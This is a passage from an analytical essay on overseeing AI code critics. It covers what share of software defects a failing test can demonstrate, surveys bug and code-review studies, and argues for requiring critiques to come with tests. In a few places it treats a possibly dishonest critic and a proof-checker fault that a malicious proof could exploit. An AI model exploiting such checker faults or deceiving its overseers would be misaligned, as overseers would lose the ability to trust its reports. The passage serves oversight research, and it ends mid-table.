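In the first five cases, people mostly agree on what the program must not do. An empty DNS record is wrong, and so is a secret key that two strangers share. The critic lacks a harness that turns the defect into an executable check, but can often build one. For speed faults, someone also has to decide how slow is too slow.

When the specification is wrong, the critic has no oracle, meaning a trusted source of correct outputs to test the code against. People who objected to Robodebt in 2017 were disputing what the law required, so a better test harness would not have helped them.

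Two people can agree about everything a program does and still disagree about whether it is maintainable enough to accept. Running the program cannot settle this, because both would predict the same output. They disagree about how much work future changes will take, or about taste.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, call a disputed requirement "groundable" if an independent check can determine whether the code meets it. They had AI reviewers judge 122 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix real software issues. With organised but unchecked notes on each attempt, GPT-4.1 caught 69% of the defective ones and also rejected 62% of the acceptable ones. When given the official test results instead, it judged all 122 correctly. Those tests also defined which attempts counted as defective, so the experiment mainly measured whether a reviewer can use a decisive result. Even with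 the test results, Qwen-2.5-72B rejected 47% of the acceptable attempts.

### The harmless data race and the unexplained constant

Some defects do not fit into one group. One example is a C++ data race that gives the right answer in every thread order under today's compiler. A race detector reports it and the C++ standard supplies the oracle, so a harness should be enough unless the code's owner considers the race harmless. Such an owner accepts the detector's report but rejects the standard as the oracle.

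The data race also resembles the eleven tax rates, since neither does any harm until someone makes a change. The main difference is that the C++ committee has written a rule against data races, while the shop has no rule against repeating a tax rate. If the shop adopts one, a few lines of code can enforce it. So which group a defect belongs to depends on what people have agreed beforehand as well as on the code.

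Dual_EC_DRBG, the random number generator with a possible back door, is harder to place. A program containing the secret number e would be an excellent executable check. Shumow and Ferguson could not write that program, but they could show that it must exist. Because the number of points on the curve is prime, starting at Q and repeatedly adding Q reaches every point before the sequence repeats. One of those points is P, and e is the number of copies of Q that add up to P.

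A seven-hour clock works the same way. Starting from 0, steps of three lead to 3, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4 and back to 0, which covers every hour because 7 is prime. On a six-hour clock, steps of three reach only 3 and 0.

So the harness exists, but an honest critic has no practical way to find it. No test or theorem can establish whether anyone else has it, because that is a question about people. NIST could have avoided the question by requiring constants that anyone can recompute from a published procedure. Under that rule, a critic would only have had to point out that the procedure was missing.

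### Proofs that a computer can check

Shumow and Ferguson's argument is short enough for a mathematician to check by hand. Proofs about programs are usually much longer, but a computer can check them if the author writes out every step in a formal language.

In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed using such proofs to accept code from strangers, an approach they call proof-carrying code. Suppose a user wants to run a program inside the kernel, the core of an operating system, where a mistake could damage everything else. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy, the user supplies the program with a proof that it obeys the policy, and the kernel checks the proof before running the program. Like the February test, the proof is good evidence no matter who wrote it.

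In one of their examples, the kernel gives the program access to a table entry that consists of a tag and a data word. The program may read both, but it may change the data word only if the tag is not 0. Here is a simple program that obeys this policy:

```
1  read the tag
2  if the tag is 0, go to line 4
3  write the data word
4  stop
```

The kernel works backwards from the last line to find out what has to be true for the program to be safe:

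- Line 4 needs nothing.
- Line 3 needs permission to write the data word.
- From line 2 onwards, the program needs that permission only if the tag is not 0.
- Line 1 adds the need for permission to read the tag.

The policy gives both permissions, so the proof is easy. Without line 2, the program would need permission to write the data word regardless of the tag, which the policy does not give, so no valid proof would exist.

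Necula and Lee tried their method on packet filters, small programs that select network traffic. Checking each proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran at full speed without further safety checks. The filters had no loops, which made the proofs easier. Necula and Lee considered writing proofs automatically one of the most serious obstacles to wider use.

A proof can cover every input, every schedule or every pair of runs. It can also establish that a server eventually answers every request, which no finite run can show. Tests cover much less. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and its patches passed the hidden tests on 85% of them. After other AI agents searched for inputs on which those patches behaved differently from the human fix, only 58.2% of tasks still counted as solved, although a difference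 from the human fix is not always a defect.

A critic usually wants to prove that a program does not meet its requirement. Such a proof is as good as a failing test for anyone who trusts the proof checker, and it can also cover requirements that no single run could violate.

### How often AI systems succeed at writing proofs

Dafny and Lean are the dominant languages for this work. Dafny's verifier passes much of the reasoning to an automatic solver, while Lean requires a more explicit proof, which a small program called the kernel checks step by step. Lean's proofs are harder to write, but relying on them requires trusting less software. In *Vericoding*, a 2025 benchmark, models must write programs with proofs that the programs meet a given formal specification. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), at least one of the models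 tested solved 82.2% of the benchmark's Dafny problems, but only 26.8% of its Lean problems.

Results have improved a lot since then. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) presents EasyProver, which is built around an Anthropic model, Fable 5, without extra training. The first three rows below show its results. The earlier AlgoVeri figure, for Gemini 3 Flash, comes from *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026). For DafnyBench, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports the original result, by Claude 3 Opus, and *AxDafny* (2026) gives the later one.

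| Benchmark | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA (189 tasks, Lean) | 4.9% | 100% |
| AlgoVeri (77 tasks, Lean) | 7.8% | 100% |
| NTP4VC (600 tasks, Lean) | 3.0% | 99.5% |
| DafnyBench (782 tasks, Dafny) | 68% | 92.7% |

EasyProver's successes include proving a statement false, while the earlier figures count only proofs. This makes little difference on NTP4VC, where only nine of the 597 successes were refutations. DafnyBench is also an easier task, because the program and specification already exist and the AI system only supplies the hints the verifier needs.

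For a harder test, Ganguly and colleagues had an AI system solve programming puzzles in Rust, then translated the solutions into Lean. The proofs had to deal with details such as numbers too large for fixed-size integers. Given 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 52.7% of 2,000 statements about these programs and left 943 unresolved. An overseer can conclude almost nothing from the unresolved statements, because each may be false or just hard to prove.

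### What a proof still depends on

Someone has to write the formal statement that the proof is about. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the formal statement requires only that the result be at least 0, the verifier accepts a program that always returns 0, even though the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

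Vempaty and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system for writing Dafny programs. On one benchmark, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no formal statement of what their results should be, so the verifier had checked only things like whether they finish. Their own system requires every proof to refer to a separate specification, yet 11% of its verified programs on one benchmark and 15% on another failed hidden tests.

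Writing a good specification is now often harder for AI systems than proving that code meets it. When Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a correct formal specification and a verifier, its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 85% to about 95%. Some of the gain came from learning which functions to change, but about seven points remained after allowing for that. When the model wrote its own specification, it did no better than without one. In a separate trial, only 56% of its specifications passed an audit by other AI agents, and the rest usually failed because they covered too little of what the task required.

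Models can also copy a fault from the code into the specification. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), only about a quarter of incorrect programs received a specification that matched the original requirement. Specifications that let an incorrect program pass more often did so because the faulty code had misled the model than because they were too weak. A proof based on Robodebt's specification would have shown that the program correctly divided annual income by 26.

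Ordinary tests can expose some of these mistakes. For example, a specification that accepts 0 as the largest of 5, 3 and 7 is clearly wrong. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports cases in which the verifier accepted a program and tests then revealed a weak or missing requirement.

The overseer must also trust the checker. In July 2026, Lean (2026) fixed a fault in its kernel that let a malicious program get a false statement accepted. An independently written checker did not have this fault, but it had a different bug, and the person who discovered the kernel fault showed that a single proof could exploit both. Such faults matter more when the critic may be dishonest than when it makes honest mistakes.

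Other mistakes can lie outside what the proof covers. AI agents wrote a compression library called lean-zip and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that 105 million automated test runs found no memory faults in the library's own Lean code, but did find a crash in an unverified part and a memory fault in the software that runs all Lean programs. Necula and Lee's model of the processor likewise left out timing, so a proof based on it could not have ruled out a leak like KyberSlash.

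For maintainability, there may be no change in behaviour to prove. Ma and colleagues tried to build formal specifications for 266 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. In 22 of them, the human patch changed no behaviour that their specifications could describe, and most of those patches only renamed or moved code.

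## What share of serious defects resists a failing test

The seven cases show that no failing test can demonstrate some serious defects, but they were chosen for that reason, so they are little evidence of how common such defects are. No study seems to have measured the share directly. The closest measurements range from about a quarter to more than three quarters, mostly because researchers counted different kinds of defects. The share also depends on whether we count only failing tests in the strict sense or any executable check (the wide sense).

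### Severe failures in five distributed systems

The best figures on defects that did real damage come from *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* by Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014). They studied 198 user-reported failures in five systems that store or process data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, Redis, Hadoop MapReduce and the Hadoop file system, HDFS. They picked the failures at random from reports that developers had confirmed and rated "Blocker", "Critical" or "Major".

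They call a failure deterministic if some sequence of input events always produces it. An input event can be a user writing a file, an administrator changing a setting or a machine dropping off the network. One HDFS failure needs three events:

1. A user uploads a block of data while only one storage machine is running. HDFS stores it as version 100 and makes a note to copy version 100 to another machine later.
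2. The user adds to the block, which becomes version 101. HDFS does not update the note.
3. A second storage machine starts. HDFS asks the first machine to copy version 100, and the first machine refuses because it holds version 101.

The block stays on one machine, where a single disk fault could destroy it. Anyone who repeats the three steps gets the same result, so the steps are close to a failing test in the strict sense. Of the 198 failures, 147 (74%) were deterministic.

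The other 51 were not guaranteed to appear even with the right input events. In 27 of them, an input event had to arrive before or after some step inside the system. In one HBase failure, the master process wrongly marked a server as dead, recovered the data in that server's log and prepared to hand its work to another machine. The server then came back, started a new log and accepted more data. The master had read only the old log, so any data that arrived in the new log before the handover was lost. HBase's developers reproduced the failure with a unit test, a small test that calls parts of a program directly. The test starts a miniature cluster, carries out the steps in the order that loses data and counts the surviving writes.

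That unit test forces the order of events, so it is an executable check and not a failing test in the strict sense. The study's other main figure, that a unit test can reproduce 153 of the failures (77%), therefore counts both kinds of test. It also leaves out some deterministic failures that the projects' test frameworks could not handle. Redis accounts for 16 of the 45 failures that a unit test could not reproduce, because its framework only accepted command-line commands and could not simulate the loss of a machine. In the other four systems, a unit test could reproduce 82% of the failures.

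In the strict sense, about 26% of these failures resist a test, though with a sample of this size the true figure could be anywhere from 20% to 32%. The sample contains 23 hangs and 12 severe slowdowns, and a test for either needs a time limit that somebody has to choose. If none of those 35 counted as testable, the share would rise to at most 43%, since some of them are already among the 51 that resist a test.

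In the wide sense, the upper figure is 23%, from the 45 failures without a unit test. Better tools would reduce it. Twenty of the 51 non-deterministic failures came from the order in which threads ran, and Yuan and colleagues reproduced several of these by adding delays to the code. A scheduler that controls the threads should do better, since Lu and colleagues found that forcing an order between two threads was enough to trigger 96% of the concurrency bugs they studied. Only four of the 51 depended on unpredictable behaviour in the operating system or third-party libraries. If only those four still lacked a test, the share would be 2%.

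All of these percentages describe what a tester could do after the failure, with a bug report, a log and usually a repair to work from. All the defects had already survived the projects' own testing. Most of the failures (77%) needed more than one input event, and in 88% of those the order mattered. Yuan and colleagues sort the events into nine types, so even a tester who knows that three events are enough has 729 sequences of types to try. The tester must also choose the details of each event, such as which file to write or which machine to unplug.

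### The worst failures were often the easiest to test

Yuan and colleagues class 48 of the failures as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data. Of these, 92% happened because the software detected an ordinary error and then handled it badly.

In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the mistake was trivial. For example, the code for handling one rare error in MapReduce contained little more than a logging statement and a "TODO" comment, and this took down a cluster of 4,000 machines. In another 23%, the mistake was specific to the system, but any test that ran the error-handling code would have exposed it. So simple tests of that code could have revealed more than half of the catastrophic failures.

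This is some evidence that severe defects are no more resistant to testing than others, at least in systems of this kind. It is not conclusive, because the study does not report what share of the catastrophic failures were deterministic. Testing was also not always the easiest way to find these mistakes. Yuan and colleagues wrote a program, Aspirator, that checks source code for three bad patterns without running it. It found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices in nine systems, and the developers fixed or confirmed 143 of these.

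### Elusive faults in spacecraft and cloud services

Engineers have long distinguished bugs that reappear reliably from those that don't. *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software* (Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi, 2010) applies such a distinction to the on-board software of 18 NASA missions. A Bohrbug is easy to isolate and remove during testing. A Mandelbug appears to behave chaotically, and repeating the operation may get past it. Some Mandelbugs are aging-related and can make failures more frequent the longer a program runs.

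A later study of one commercial product, *Understanding Bohr-Mandel bugs through ODC Triggers and a case study* (Chillarege, 2011), estimated that roughly 20% to 40% of the bugs found in use were Mandelbugs, a share Chillarege describes as very comparable to the NASA result. He inferred each bug's type from its trigger, the condition that exposed it.

That range is consistent with the 26% for distributed systems, but the two figures measure slightly different things. A bug can count as a Mandelbug because it depends on another system or on a state that takes weeks to build up, yet a tester who can recreate that state may get the failure every time. The Mandelbug share therefore probably overstates how many bugs a strict failing test cannot demonstrate.

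Chillarege also found about the same proportion of Mandelbugs in every component and for every kind of impact on users, so his results give no reason to think that elusive bugs are less important. The proportion seemed to fall as the product aged, though he warns against generalising from one product.

Studies of cloud incidents usually sort bugs by cause, which doesn't establish whether a test could expose them. *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (Liu et al., 2019) examined 112 high-severity incidents at Microsoft's Azure service over six months of 2018 and made timing bugs one of its categories. But a test harness can trigger some timing bugs, and a bug in another category may appear only under conditions that nobody can recreate. Software bugs caused only about 40% of the incidents in that period, so the share of bugs that resist testing can't be read as a share of all outages.

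### Bug reports that nobody could reproduce

Developers often close a bug report as "works for me", meaning they tried and failed to reproduce the problem. These reports are an imperfect basis for estimating the share of defects that resist a test. *Works For Me! Characterizing Non-reproducible Bug Reports* (Erfani Joorabchi, Mirzaaghaei and Mesbah, 2014) covers 188,319 reports from six projects, including Firefox and Eclipse. Developers had marked 32,124 of them (17%) as non-reproducible at least once. The rate varied from 4% at a mobile app company to 28% for Firefox.

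The reasons turn out to have little to do with elusive bugs. The researchers read 1,643 of the reports and sorted them by cause:

| Why developers could not reproduce the problem | Share |
|---|---|
| Another repair had already fixed it | 45% |
| The user's machine, settings or add-ons differed from the developer's | 24% |
| The report lacked necessary details | 14% |
| The user and the developers disagreed about what the program should do | 12% |
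| The program behaved differently from one run to the next | 3% |
| Other reasons, such as a mistake by the user | 2% |

If the sample were typical, unpredictable behaviour would account for only about 0.5% of all bug reports, which would be far too low an estimate of the bugs that depend on timing. A developer who reproduces a race after a week of trying does not apply the label. The study's definition also requires that reading the code gives no clue to the problem, so a race that is obvious from the code would not qualify even if nobody ever reproduced it. And many users who hit a rare fault will just try again and never report it.

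The label can also reflect the report more than the defect. Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues mention a man who told Facebook about a real flaw that let anyone post on other people's pages. The company's engineers replied that his report lacked the detail they needed to reproduce the issue, and ignored it.

Developers eventually marked 3% of the non-reproducible reports as fixed. In a sample of 120 of those reports, developers had reproduced the defect and changed the code in two thirds of cases.

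### What human reviewers find

Reviewers also object to code that works, so studies of code review produce very different figures. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) covers 388 findings from a company that makes engineering software and 371 from reviews by groups of students. One of the researchers recorded the company's findings while sitting in on nine review meetings. About three quarters of all findings did not affect the program's visible behavior. Excluding false alarms, the share was 77% at the company and 85% among the students.

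More than half of these maintainability findings at the company concerned code structure, such as duplication or a function in the wrong place. About a third concerned names and comments, and a tenth concerned layout.

Mäntylä and Lassenius counted every departure from good quality that the review team agreed on, however small. The programmers had also tried out their code before the review, which removed some of the defects that a test could show. But the researchers classed doubtful cases as functional, which raised the functional count. The code was single-threaded, so none of the findings concerned timing.

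Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, checked the result by counting the changes programmers made between submitting code for review and getting it accepted, so ignored complaints did not count. They considered more than 30 projects that claimed to review their code and found only two that did so consistently: ConQAT, a tool for monitoring software quality, and GROMACS, which simulates molecules. They classified over 1,400 changes in three samples. Between 69% and 81% of the changes affected only maintainability.

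Programmers and reviewers had dropped 7% to 35% of the review comments, so the three-to-one ratio does not come just from complaints that nobody took seriously. Still, many of the changes were small. About a fifth only edited code comments, and another tenth renamed something.

(METR's finding that maintainers would refuse about half of the AI-written patches that pass the tests is a share of patches, so it can't be compared with these shares of defects.)

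### An attempt to turn review comments into tests

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment with a different purpose. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, wanted to measure whether AI reviewers notice the same problems as human ones. To build their benchmark, c-CRAB, they took 1,313 comments by human reviewers on proposed changes to open-source projects and tried to convert each one into a test. They kept fewer than one in five:

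| Step | Comments left | Reason for the losses |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,313 | |
| A language model, GPT-5.2, filters the comments | 595 | Questions, thanks and praise, but also concerns that a test could not reliably check |
| The researchers build a working copy of each project | 595 | None |
| GPT-5.2 writes a test | 481 | No test failed on the old code and passed on the repaired code within three attempts |
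| An AI agent repairs the code with only the comment as a guide | 234 | The repaired code did not pass the test |

The largest loss, the 718 comments removed by the filter, is the hardest to interpret because Zhang, Ruan and colleagues do not say how many were small talk and how many were real concerns that no test could check. GPT-5.2 wrote a test for 81% of the real concerns if all 718 were small talk, but for only 37% if all 718 were real concerns. The last step is also ambiguous, since a repair could fail because the comment was vague, the agent made a mistake or the test required one particular solution.

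Only 42 of the 234 surviving tests are failing tests in the strict sense, meaning that they run the code on some input and check what it does. One of these passes the malformed input `[1]` to a function that checks the layout of an on-screen keyboard. The function should reject the input but crashes instead. The other 192 tests inspect the source code or the functions it exposes to other programs.

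For example, a reviewer worried that a 200-character database field would be too short and asked for a `TextField` instead. The test looks for the word `TextField` in the source code, so a programmer who raised the limit to 10,000 characters would fail it. Tests like this check whether the programmer followed the reviewer's advice, but not whether the advice was right.

The number 42 probably understates what ordinary tests could do, because GPT-5.2 was free to write any kind of test. An ordinary test could have tried to save 300 characters to the database field, for example. However, GPT-5.2 could see the repaired code while writing the tests, which a critic who finds a new defect cannot do.

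Two of the researchers also compared 50 of the tests with the original comments, and the paper reports 84% agreement. In the remaining cases, the test covered only part of the comment or was tied too closely to one solution.

### Why the same program can give both answers

Suppose a program has 1,000 defects. Of these, 750 only make the code harder to change, 200 give a wrong result every time on some input, and 50 depend on timing. These numbers are invented but roughly match the proportions above.

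If reviewers find all 1,000 defects in this program, a researcher who studies their reviews will correctly report that 80% resist a failing test: the 750 maintainability defects and the 50 that depend on timing. A researcher who waits for the program to fail will see only the 250 defects that can cause a failure. Those include the 50 timing defects, so this researcher will correctly report 20%.

Neither figure is the share of *serious* defects. Suppose that half of the 250 functional defects are serious, which makes 100 repeatable ones and 25 that depend on timing. The answer then depends on how many of the maintainability defects are serious:

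| Maintainability defects that are serious | Serious defects in total | Share that resists a failing test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 20% |
| 1 in 50 | 140 | 29% |
| 1 in 10 | 200 | 50% |
| 1 in 3 | 375 | 73% |

Nobody seems to know which row is closest to the truth. Mäntylä and Lassenius knew of no research linking a defect's technical type to its severity, and they did not rate severity themselves. Beller and colleagues did not rate it either, and c-CRAB did not. Yuan and colleagues selected for severity, but only among failures.

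Rating maintainability defects one at a time may not make sense. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment by Bandi and colleagues with two systems that did the same job, one with a worse structure. Adding features to the worse one took 28% longer, and fixing errors took 36% longer. Most owners would call that delay serious, but it came from the structure as a whole, and a reviewer might reasonably have called any one misplaced function minor.

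### Defects that nobody counted

Most of the seven cases would not have appeared in these studies. A study of incidents could include the DynamoDB race and the overloaded lease manager, because users noticed the failures they caused. Kyber's slow division caused no such failure, since a secret that leaks through timing produces none of the crashes, wrong results, lost data, hangs, slowdowns or exhausted resources that Yuan and colleagues use as categories. Debian's predictable keys also gave users no failure to notice, because they worked normally for almost twenty months.

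Robodebt would probably be missing too, because a program that follows its specification seldom gets a bug report that developers confirm. Mäntylä and Lassenius excluded faults in the requirements from their classification.

Even among ordinary failures, sampling can leave out the difficult ones. Yuan and colleagues included only reports that ended in a repair or a change of settings. A failure that nobody could reproduce or explain was unlikely to be included, so the true share that resists a test may be higher than 26%.

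Bug collections that researchers build from tests have this problem most severely. Every task in SWE-bench comes with tests that the original code fails, because the benchmark could not score a solution otherwise. None of its defects therefore resist a test, whatever the share is elsewhere. The same is true, in the wide sense, of the final version of c-CRAB, which is useful here only because of its record of discarded comments.

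### Rough ranges for each population

The ranges below are inferences from the published figures, not the researchers' own claims. Each range estimates the share of defects that resist a failing test.

| Population | Strict sense | Wide sense |
|---|---|---|
| Severe failures in five distributed systems | 20–43% | 2–23% |
| Bugs found in use in one commercial product | At most 20–40% | Lower, but unmeasured |
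| All bug reports in six projects | Over 0.5%, with no known upper limit | Unknown |
| Problems that human reviewers raise, of any severity | 69–97% | 19–82% |

The low end of the strict range for reviewers' findings is the share of maintainability changes in GROMACS, on the assumption that a failing test could show every functional problem. The high end counts only c-CRAB's 42 tests of behaviour and treats all 1,313 comments as real concerns. The high end is certainly too pessimistic, since some of the comments were plainly small talk.

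The low end of the range, 19%, assumes that the automated filter discarded only small talk and that all 481 tests were fair. The high end, 82%, assumes that everything the filter discarded was a real concern and that only the final 234 tests were fair. This range is too wide to be much use as an estimate, and much of the uncertainty comes from the filter, which did not separate small talk from real concerns.

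Critics of new code work before release, so the last row is the closest match for them. But AI critics may raise a different mix of problems than human reviewers do. The four AI review tools tested on c-CRAB commented less often than humans on design, documentation and maintainability, and more often on unusual inputs and missing tests. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues judged 84% of a small sample of the tools' comments useful, so the difference was not just due to useless comments. The share of problems raised by such critics that resist a strict failing test is probably below the range for human reviewers, though nobody has measured it.

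### How to measure the share properly

A proper study would have to collect defects whether or not anyone can test for them. Researchers could follow a few dozen projects for several years and record every problem that reviewers, users, operators and security researchers report, including those found only by reading the code. Experts would then decide which reports are right and how serious each defect is. They should do this before anyone tries to write a test, because a dramatic failure might make a defect seem more serious.

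Next, other engineers would get each confirmed defect, the code as it was at the time, and a fixed time limit, say two working days. They would try to write a failing test in the strict sense and, if that did not work, any executable check. They should not see the repair, since a critic would not have it. To avoid tests like the one that looks for `TextField`, two programmers could repair each defect independently. A test would count only if it failed on the original code and passed on both repairs.

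The researchers would also need to record why an attempt failed. A bigger budget or a better AI system would remove the obstacle if the harness takes three weeks to build, but not if nobody can agree on the requirement.

The study would need about 385 serious defects to estimate a share near 50% to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. If one confirmed defect in ten is serious, it would have to assess about 3,850 confirmed defects to find that many.

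Such a study would still miss defects that nobody found. Two teams that review the same code independently can roughly estimate how many there are. Suppose one team finds 60 defects, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's defects, so its own 50 are probably about half of the total, which suggests 100 defects. The two teams together found 80, so about 20 remain. This calculation assumes that all defects are equally easy to find. Both teams will tend to miss the same difficult ones, so more than 20 probably remain, and many of those may be defects that no failing test can demonstrate.

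## The case for accepting only critiques that come with a failing test

The test-only rule would discard much of what human reviewers say. In the c-CRAB experiment, only 42 of 1,313 review comments became failing tests in the strict sense. But the rule would also discard reports of defects that do not exist, and a person who cannot read code has few other ways to filter them out.

Suppose a function correctly returns the number of days in February. A critic writes that century years are not leap years, that the function ignores this exception, and that every date after February 2000 will therefore be off by one. The critic is wrong, because century years divisible by 400 do have a leap day. But the critique sounds like expert advice, and if the overseer believes it, a programmer will break a working function.

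Under the rule, the critic has to attach a test that calls the function with 2000 and expects 28 days in February. The test fails because the function returns 29. The overseer looks in an almanac, finds that February 2000 had 29 days, and rejects the critique. To write the test, the critic had to reduce a paragraph about calendars to one number that anyone can look up.

### When the rule pays off

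How much the rule helps depends on how often the critic is right. Suppose an overseer who cannot check critiques any other way receives 100 of them, and either believes them all or applies the rule. Suppose also that half of the true critiques come with a failing test, and that one false critique in ten comes with a wrong test that the overseer fails to spot. These two shares are invented, but they show how the balance shifts:

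| True critiques out of 100 | True critiques lost | False critiques stopped | The rule is better unless a missed defect costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 85.5 | 34 false alarms |
| 15 | 7.5 | 76.5 | 10 false alarms |
| 50 | 25 | 45 | 1.8 false alarms |
| 80 | 40 | 18 | 0.45 false alarms |

A false alarm wastes a programmer's time and sometimes leads to a new bug. A missed defect can do far more harm than 34 false alarms if it exposes a secret key, and less than one if it misplaces a logo. Requiring a failing test is sensible for most ordinary code when the critic is poor, but hard to justify when the critic is right four times in five, unless the defects are trivial.

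### OpenAI's critics in 2024

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to find faults in code that ChatGPT had written. They paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in the code and describe each one. CriticGPT and other contractors then reviewed the code. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than they did.

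The critic also reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Critiques with more claims were more likely to include the hidden bug, but also more likely to include a nonexistent one. When contractors who could read code started from the critic's draft and deleted what they disagreed with, they caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

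Even they found critiques difficult to judge. They agreed with one another more often when they had a description of the real bug, and McAleese and colleagues say they planted bugs partly because obscure claims are hard to check.

In another trial, the critic looked for problems in ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that it had found something serious. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The critic probably found many faults that people had overlooked, but the comparison cannot rule out that it also persuaded some contractors of faults that weren't there. An overseer who knows less than the contractors would be easier to persuade.

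### Models that reject correct code

Studies since CriticGPT have measured more directly how often language models reject good code. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave three models correct solutions to more than 700 small programming tasks and asked them to judge, without running any code, whether each solution met its written requirement. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the correct solutions. When the prompt also asked it to explain its verdict and fix any fault, it accepted only 11.0%.

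*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, paired each correct solution with a buggy one and tested five models. Asked for a plain yes or no, the models rejected between 26% and 57% of the correct HumanEval solutions, and between 35% and 75% on MBPP, another set of Python tasks. GPT-4o rejected 26% on HumanEval, against 48% in the earlier study, so the exact rates depend heavily on the set-up. On MBPP, asking GPT-4o for an explanation cut the number of buggy programs it accepted from 19 to 0 but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451, which is about 14 extra false alarms for each extra bug caught.

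Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons models gave for 4,190 false rejections. In 48% of them, the model claimed an error in the program's logic, often without an example that someone could check. In another 14%, it relied on a requirement that was not in the task description. The test-only rule works well against the claimed logic errors, because a critic that cannot name an input has nothing to submit, but it is less effective against invented requirements, because a critic can write a test for one and the program will fail it.

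They then added a filter that ran the code. Whenever a model rejected a program and offered a repair, the filter ran both versions on the benchmark's own tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o had written. If the original passed and the repair changed nothing or made things worse, the filter overturned the rejection. Across the five models, the average false rejection rate fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. The share of buggy programs accepted rose by at most 2.5 percentage points for any model.

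These results overstate how well the method would work on new code, because the benchmark's tests had already established which programs were correct, and an overseer would not have those tests. The correct programs presumably pass them, so some of the remaining false rejections probably occur because GPT-4o's extra tests check for the wrong behavior.

### Newer reviewers

Those models are all well behind the current ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) tested newer models on hardware code, which describes a digital circuit in a language such as Verilog. Each of the 12 models judged whether 228 circuit modules met their specifications, one at a time and without simulating them. Half of the modules were correct, and half had a fault that a simulation had confirmed. Most of the faults were real mistakes by AI code generators.

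Together the models rejected correct modules 325 times and missed faulty ones 59 times. Llama 3.3 70B made about half of the misses. The next table shows five of the 12 models. Its last column assumes that one module in ten is faulty. That figure is invented, but it is closer to ordinary work than one in two.

| Model | Faulty modules accepted | Correct modules rejected | Share of its "buggy" verdicts that would be right |
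|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 17% |

The best reviewers rarely reject correct Verilog code. Others miss just as few faults, but most of the alarms they raise would be false. These weaker reviewers misapplied Verilog's rules, objected to legal language features, and invented requirements, for example about how a circuit should reset.

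A model can also correctly label code as buggy for the wrong reason. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both flagged a module with a faulty reset, but their explanations cited a legal construct and did not mention the reset. An engineer who followed that advice would have changed a correct line and left the bug in place. 94% of the models' correct "buggy" verdicts named the real defect. A failing test would have been useful even for the other 6%, because it would have kept failing after the wrong repair.

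There are simpler remedies than the rule. Mahmud found that GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86% when it had to trace the circuit's behaviour before giving its verdict. Telling three of the weaker models to trace the behaviour after the verdict did not help. This fits the earlier Python results. The prompts that made GPT-4o so strict asked for the verdict first. When Jin and Chen had it describe the required and actual behaviour before comparing them, it accepted 85% of the correct HumanEval solutions instead of 52%.

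An overseer who has one of the best reviewers therefore needs the rule less than one who has an average reviewer, at least for small pieces of code. The modules had between 6 and 134 lines, and most came from a public benchmark that the models may have seen in training. None of these studies included a critic that was trying to deceive. A failing test keeps its value when the critic is dishonest, but a good score on a benchmark where the critics were honest does not.

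### A weak judge with a strong test

Guo and colleagues designed their experiment with AI reviewers to find out whether a test can compensate when the overseer is much less capable than the system that wrote the code. Of GPT-5.4's 154 attempts to fix software issues, 101 were defective, and 76 of those left out something the issue required.

A search option in the web framework Django was supposed to accept only True and False. GPT-5.4 added a line that rejects any value `not in (True, False)`, along with a test of its own. The check still lets the number 1 through, because Python treats 1 as equal to True. A reviewer has to know this quirk to find the fault by reading, whereas a test that uses 1 exposes it immediately. Among 32 attempts that the researchers used for development, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, was given only the patches and accepted all nine incomplete ones.

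The next table gives the results for all six reviewers on the other 122 attempts, first with unchecked notes about each patch and then with the official test results:

| Reviewer | Defects caught with notes | Defects caught with test results | Good patches rejected with notes | Good patches rejected with test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
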